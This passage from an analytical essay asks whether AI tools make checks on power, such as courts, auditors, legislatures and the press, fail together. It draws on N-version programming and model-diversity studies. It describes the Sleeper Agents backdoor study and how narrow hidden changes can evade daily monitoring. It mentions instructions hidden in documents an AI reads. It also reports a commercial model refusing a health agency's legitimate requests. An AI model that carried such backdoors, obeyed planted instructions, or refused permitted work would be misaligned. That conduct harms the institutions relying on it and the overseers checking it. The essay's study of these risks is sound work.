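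One objection is that people usually obey. Bork fired Cox, and most of Sinclair's anchors read the script. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men obeyed instructions to give another person what they were told were electric shocks, up to the highest level, though critics have since argued that some of the men didn't believe the shocks were real. In a later version, each man sat beside two others who were secretly working for Milgram and refused to continue, and only four of 40 went to the highest level.

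Even so, a plan that needs many people is harder to carry out than one person's rate of obedience suggests. Suppose ten officials must each carry out part of an unlawful order, and each has a 0.65 chance of obeying, as in Milgram's first experiment. If they decide independently, all ten obey about 1 per cent of the time. If a shared fear or party gives their decisions a correlation of 0.3, all ten obey about 20 per cent of the time in the shared-draw model. If ten copies of one AI model do the work instead, and the model has the same 0.65 chance of obeying, all ten obey about 65 per cent of the time, because the copies nearly always act alike.

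This reasoning can also favour AI. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them in every office at once, and it has no family or pension that anyone could threaten. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models in this way. Models already refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic fixed the problem. This obstructed legitimate work, and the appeals court in Washington counted refusals against the company.

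An AI system's refusal also has less effect than an official's. Richardson's resignation made public what Nixon had ordered. When a model declines a request in a private conversation, only the user sees the refusal, and the user can rephrase the request or try a different model. Anthropic's two restrictions on the military were only contract terms, which the company could not enforce technically and could hardly monitor, because it can't see what the department asks Claude. The arrangement that keeps a supplier from steering the Pentagon also keeps it from seeing and reporting misuse.

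In this dispute, the people who refused ran a company, Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told them that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He could move on to someone more willing, as Nixon did. Anthropic, like Richardson, made sure the public knew why.

### What makes steering harder

An institution can protect itself from sudden changes by using a fixed version of a model. Suppliers let software developers request a dated version, which stays the same until the supplier retires it. This would have protected a court's own tool from an update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering. The protection is incomplete if the supplier can still change its filters, much as CrowdStrike's customers received the faulty file even on older versions of its software. The only monitoring filter in the Pentagon's copy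 of Claude records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything.

A stronger protection is to download an openly released model and run it in-house. No supplier can then alter that copy, and no export order can remove it from computers already running it. But the institution has to maintain the model and correct its faults, and it still inherits whatever slant the developer trained in. Hosting a model in-house also shifts power to whoever controls the institution's computers. If one ministry hosts a model for every court in the country, the minister can change it for all of them at once, as a supplier could have.

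Using several suppliers limits how far one company's decision can spread, provided that one government doesn't control them all.

Institutions can also test their AI systems for changes. An audit office could put the same 300 test cases to its system every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. It would have to repeat each case, because a model's answers can vary even when nobody has changed it. If somebody had changed how the model treats one case in a hundred, the test would include at least one affected case 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the change affected only one case in ten thousand, such as contracts with a minister's brother, the test would include one about 3 per cent of the time.

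Such narrow changes are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A daily comparison also wouldn't reveal a slant present from the start, because there would be no earlier answers to compare it with.

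Publishing an AI's instructions makes changes to them easier to detect. After the May 2025 incident, xAI put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anyone could read each change. Readers still have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use, and the prompts don't show how the model was trained. The Defense Department avoids some of these problems by doing its own tests on every new version of Claude before approving it. A county court with a commercial subscription has no comparable testing lab, and may learn of a change only when someone outside notices it, as happened with GPT-4o.

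## Could AI make checks more independent than people do?

There is a serious case that AI could make checks on power fail together less often than people do. An audit office can test its AI system every morning, which it could never do with its staff. It can also try several systems and keep the two whose mistakes overlap least, which is not how anyone chooses judges or editors. The other arguments are that an AI system has no career or family for anyone to threaten, and that it could give badly staffed institutions their own analysis, where they now rely on the government's.

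### A reviewer nobody can threaten

Zhao Gao made officials call a deer a horse because he could prosecute those who refused. An AI system would have labelled it a deer however many officials he prosecuted, because it has no pension to lose and no use for a bribe. AI also makes silence harder to enforce. Intimidation works best when only a few people have read the documents, but if they are public, thousands of people can run them through the same system and get the same warning.

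Threats can still reach the people around the system, though. An auditor who receives a warning has to decide whether to publish it, and publishing it could still end his career. Suppose fear silences all four checks on 3 per cent of serious abuses. Even an AI system that detected everything would leave those 3 per cent unpunished, because the officials already knew about them. A law could require the office to publish every warning automatically, but the government would then have a reason to press the supplier instead. Federal agencies began dropping Anthropic within hours of the president's order, and any supplier with investors and staff has a lot to lose. A dishonest contractor may not need to bribe anyone if he can hide instructions to the system in the tender documents it reads.

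AI therefore helps most against fear when its findings reach people the government can't punish, such as foreign reporters.

### Analysis for checks with too few staff

Most senators voted on the Iraq war without reading beyond the summary of the intelligence estimate. With an AI system cleared for secret documents, every senator's office could have asked which claims lacked direct evidence. If the system could also have searched the Department of Energy's reports, it might have found the rocket dimensions that the CIA's analysts had missed. AI could similarly help a defence lawyer who receives thousands of pages from prosecutors shortly before a trial, or a local newspaper with one reporter.

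How much independence this adds depends on who else uses the system. Suppose a legislature follows an AI system on a share *d* of matters and the press doesn't use it at all. If the system fails as often as people do, and its failures have nothing to do with theirs, then

correlation = (1 − d)·r₀

where r₀ is the correlation between the legislature and the press without AI. If r₀ is 0.3 and the legislature follows the system half the time, the correlation falls to 0.15. If the press then starts to follow the same system on half of its own matters, the correlation rises to 0.33, slightly above where it began. The legislature keeps its new independence only while the other checks use something else. And if the system's mistakes resemble people's as closely as colleagues' mistakes resemble one another, the correlation stays at 0.3 throughout the legislature's experiment.

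Better analysis also can't replace missing evidence. Senators with excellent software still could not have questioned Curveball. In a criminal trial, a defence lawyer can tell an AI system to argue against the prosecution even if the prosecutors use the same system. But if the system misreads a laboratory report, it will probably misread it for both sides.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers tried to build variety into software long before AI. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and some Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. The method relies on the same arithmetic as Landau's defence of duplication in government, so it works as promised only if the programs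 fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

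The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while the researchers' statistics imply about 126 if the failures had been unrelated. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from California failed on all 323 cases that one from Virginia got wrong.

Much of the overlap came from misunderstandings that several students shared. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson suggested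 that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, which is the idea behind the graded-difficulty model.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that, on the one problem they tested, separately written programs did not fail independently, so a group of them may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

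Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to AI systems that write and run their own code, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random cases.

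| | Programs by students (Knight and Leveson) | Programs by AI (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Cases expected if failures were unrelated | About 126 | About 115 |
| Pairs of faulty programs that failed on exactly the same cases | 0 of 210 | 121 of 210 |

Each experiment happened to produce 21 faulty programs, which make 210 pairs. No two of the students' faulty programs failed the same number of times, so no pair can have failed on exactly the same cases. More than half of the AI pairs failed on exactly the same cases, including 87 pairs whose programs were written by different agent systems. Many of the AI programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification concerned the smallest circle that contains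 them.

This evidence is unusually direct because people and AI worked from the same specification and researchers could check every answer. The AI programs were more often faultless, and they failed together on fewer cases. But two faulty AI programs were much more likely to be faulty in the same way than two faulty programs written by people. An auditor with a faulty AI reviewer would learn less from adding a second AI reviewer than from adding a person. The comparison is rough because the people were students in the 1980s who wrote only in Pascal, and the two experiments used different random cases.

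Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three AI programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two members of a group shared. The worst group's 419 failures seem to be the cases that exposed the common mistake.

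The real advantage of designed variety is that someone who has run such a test can leave out the programs with the common mistake. But Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a group of checks together misses no more than one abuse in ten thousand, a researcher would need to plant about 30,000 abuses and see no joint failure.

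### Choosing models that differ

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of variety make AI-written programs fail more independently. They used 12 models, five programming languages and three styles of instruction to solve 224 programming problems. Taking a vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that unrelated failures would have produced. When all five solutions came from one model, that share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the instructions. An office that runs one model three times, as an auditor, a lawyer and a sceptic, probably gains little independence.

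Most institutions don't have hundreds of test cases with known answers, so it would help to predict from ordinary text which models will fail together. In September 2026, Tieman and Markou proposed a way to do this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran the text through a compression program, which shrinks a file by finding repeated patterns. If two models write with similar patterns, their answers shrink more when compressed together. The researchers repeated this with scrambled text to remove the effect of how often each character appears, and treated what was left as the distance between two models.

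They then gave the models ten unrelated tests and measured how much more often each pair chose the same wrong answer than chance would predict. On all ten tests, pairs that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for how accurate the models were and how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant fifth. When they grouped pairs by similarity of meaning instead, the averages were nearly the same (0.141 and 0.139), so two models that express different ideas may still make the same mistakes.

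The method needs only the models' answers, so a court could use it without a supplier's help. But distance predicts shared errors only weakly. The average rank correlation was −0.216, which explains about 5 per cent of the variation, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a group of distant models makes better decisions. A minister who wanted the checks on him to fail together could also use the method to find the closest pair.

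### Keeping people's judgement separate

An official's independence also depends on whether she forms a view before she sees the AI system's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement, in which AI advises and a person decides, with one in which a person and an AI system each judge the case alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

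The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 existing judgements in ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting false headlines and predicting rearrest. Separate judgement was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received correct advice that contradicted them accepted it only 34 per cent of the time, while a second person who had not seen the advice reached the correct answer 71 per cent of the time. The rule required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

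When the AI system was wrong, the rule did about 12 points worse than AI advice. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI system, whereas people who had already reached their own answer usually stuck to it. Berger and colleagues point out that the AI system was right 77 per cent of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. But a corrupt minister will look for the cases it gets wrong.

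Suppose each auditor catches 30 per cent of abuses, and the AI system always catches four fifths of the types of abuse and never catches the rest. If the minister picks a type the system never catches, an investigation starts only if the first auditor objects and the second agrees, which happens 9 per cent of the time. One auditor working alone would catch 30 per cent. A rule that makes decisions more accurate on average can therefore weaken a check against someone who knows its gaps. If an objection from either the auditor or the system were enough to start an investigation, the chance of catching the abuse would stay at 30 per cent for that type and reach 86 per cent across all abuses, but there would be more false alarms.

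Another problem with consulting several AI systems is the pressure to agree with them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 260 people to predict facts such as a stranger's income, and then showed them advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right 70 per cent of the time. In two of the three tasks, people gave better answers with three advisers than with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

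People were much more likely to follow the advisers when they all agreed. In the income task with three advisers, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 84 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44 per cent if one adviser dissented. People who had been right when the majority was wrong kept their answer 21 per cent of the time against a unanimous panel and 60 per cent when one adviser dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose advisers that made different predictions. Commercial models that share errors would agree more often when they were wrong, which is when an official most needs to see a dissent.

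An AI system can also leave more of the thinking to the person. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write essays with no AI, with one assistant, or with Claude and ChatGPT together in different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence. People with one assistant had slightly more similar ideas than people with none, but the ideas of people with two assistants were about as varied as those of people without AI. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant. The experiment changed both the number of models and their roles, so it cannot separate their effects, though Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that the second model may matter more than the roles.

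*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which people invented new uses for car parts. When GPT-4.1 rewrote their ideas, the ideas became more alike, and most people in a sample of conversations accepted the rewrite without developing it. When it offered analogies and asked questions instead, the ideas became more varied than at the start, though no more varied than those of people using an ordinary chatbot, and people found the work more demanding. An AI system could likewise ask an auditor who else bid for a contract and leave her to find out. But if every auditor got the same questions from the same system, they might all miss something it didn't ask about, such as whether the minister's brother had an interest in the contract.

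### A model for each party

Parties might choose AI systems as they already choose newspapers and judges. That would protect the public in some ways, because the opposition would have a tool it trusted to examine the government, and no single supplier could change the advice both sides received. But it would also make the existing partisan blocs more rigid. A Republican judge who now rules against a Republican president might be less likely to do so if his clerks relied on a tool his party had chosen.

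Parties also have a reason to choose tools that favour them. In the earlier example, two blocs each miss one abuse in ten. If the ruling party's tool never flagged the government's abuses, only the opposition would be left to catch them, and the chance that both blocs miss an abuse would rise from 1 to 10 per cent.

If everyone used one model, neither party could dismiss its findings as the other side's propaganda, and both could test it. But its mistakes would affect both parties. In the two-bloc example, a common cause of error across the blocs almost doubled joint failure, even when that cause was weak. Separate tools for each party could also share mistakes without anyone noticing. Two companies might build a conservative assistant and a progressive one on the same underlying model and change only the instructions. The assistants would give different answers about taxes, but if one failed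 to detect a forged invoice, the other probably would too.

### What independence would require

Even institutions that want different models will struggle to find them. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and shared model families among the reasons their programs might resemble one another, and a buyer can't change either one. Using a single supplier is also cheaper, because a second one means another contract and another round of testing.

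Institutions also have an incentive to buy the same model. Suppose the audit office uses the best model available, which misses 10 per cent of abuses. If the court buys the same model, both miss the same 10 per cent. If the court buys a different model that misses 15 per cent, and the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.4, both miss only about 6 per cent of abuses. The second choice protects the public better, but it gives the court a worse record and is harder to defend.

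Officials may also prefer a tool that rarely flags problems, and AI makes one easier to find. A minister can run a hundred old contracts through several models and buy the one that raises the fewest warnings, but he can't test large numbers of human auditors this way.

For AI to make checks more independent, each institution would need to choose its own system, without influence from the people it oversees. The systems would have to use different underlying models, and someone would have to test them together on planted abuses, since testing each one alone can't show whether they make the same mistakes. Officials would need to record their own view before seeing the system's. One objection from a person or a system should be enough to start an inquiry, and whoever publishes the result would need protection from the people it embarrasses.

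No court, legislature or newsroom is known to meet all of these conditions. Many Pakistani judges have the same assistant, JudgeGPT, and can consult it before forming a view. The House of Representatives offers the same Copilot to staff of both parties. The Defense Department tests each new version of Claude before using it, but not to find out whether the department and the committees that oversee it would make the same mistakes.

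Newsrooms may be closest to using AI to become more independent, because they can choose their own tools and one newspaper can expose an abuse without anyone else's agreement. But few have the money to test several models. A legislature could move closer to this goal more cheaply by letting the minority party's staff choose their own AI supplier, if someone checks that its model differs from the majority's.
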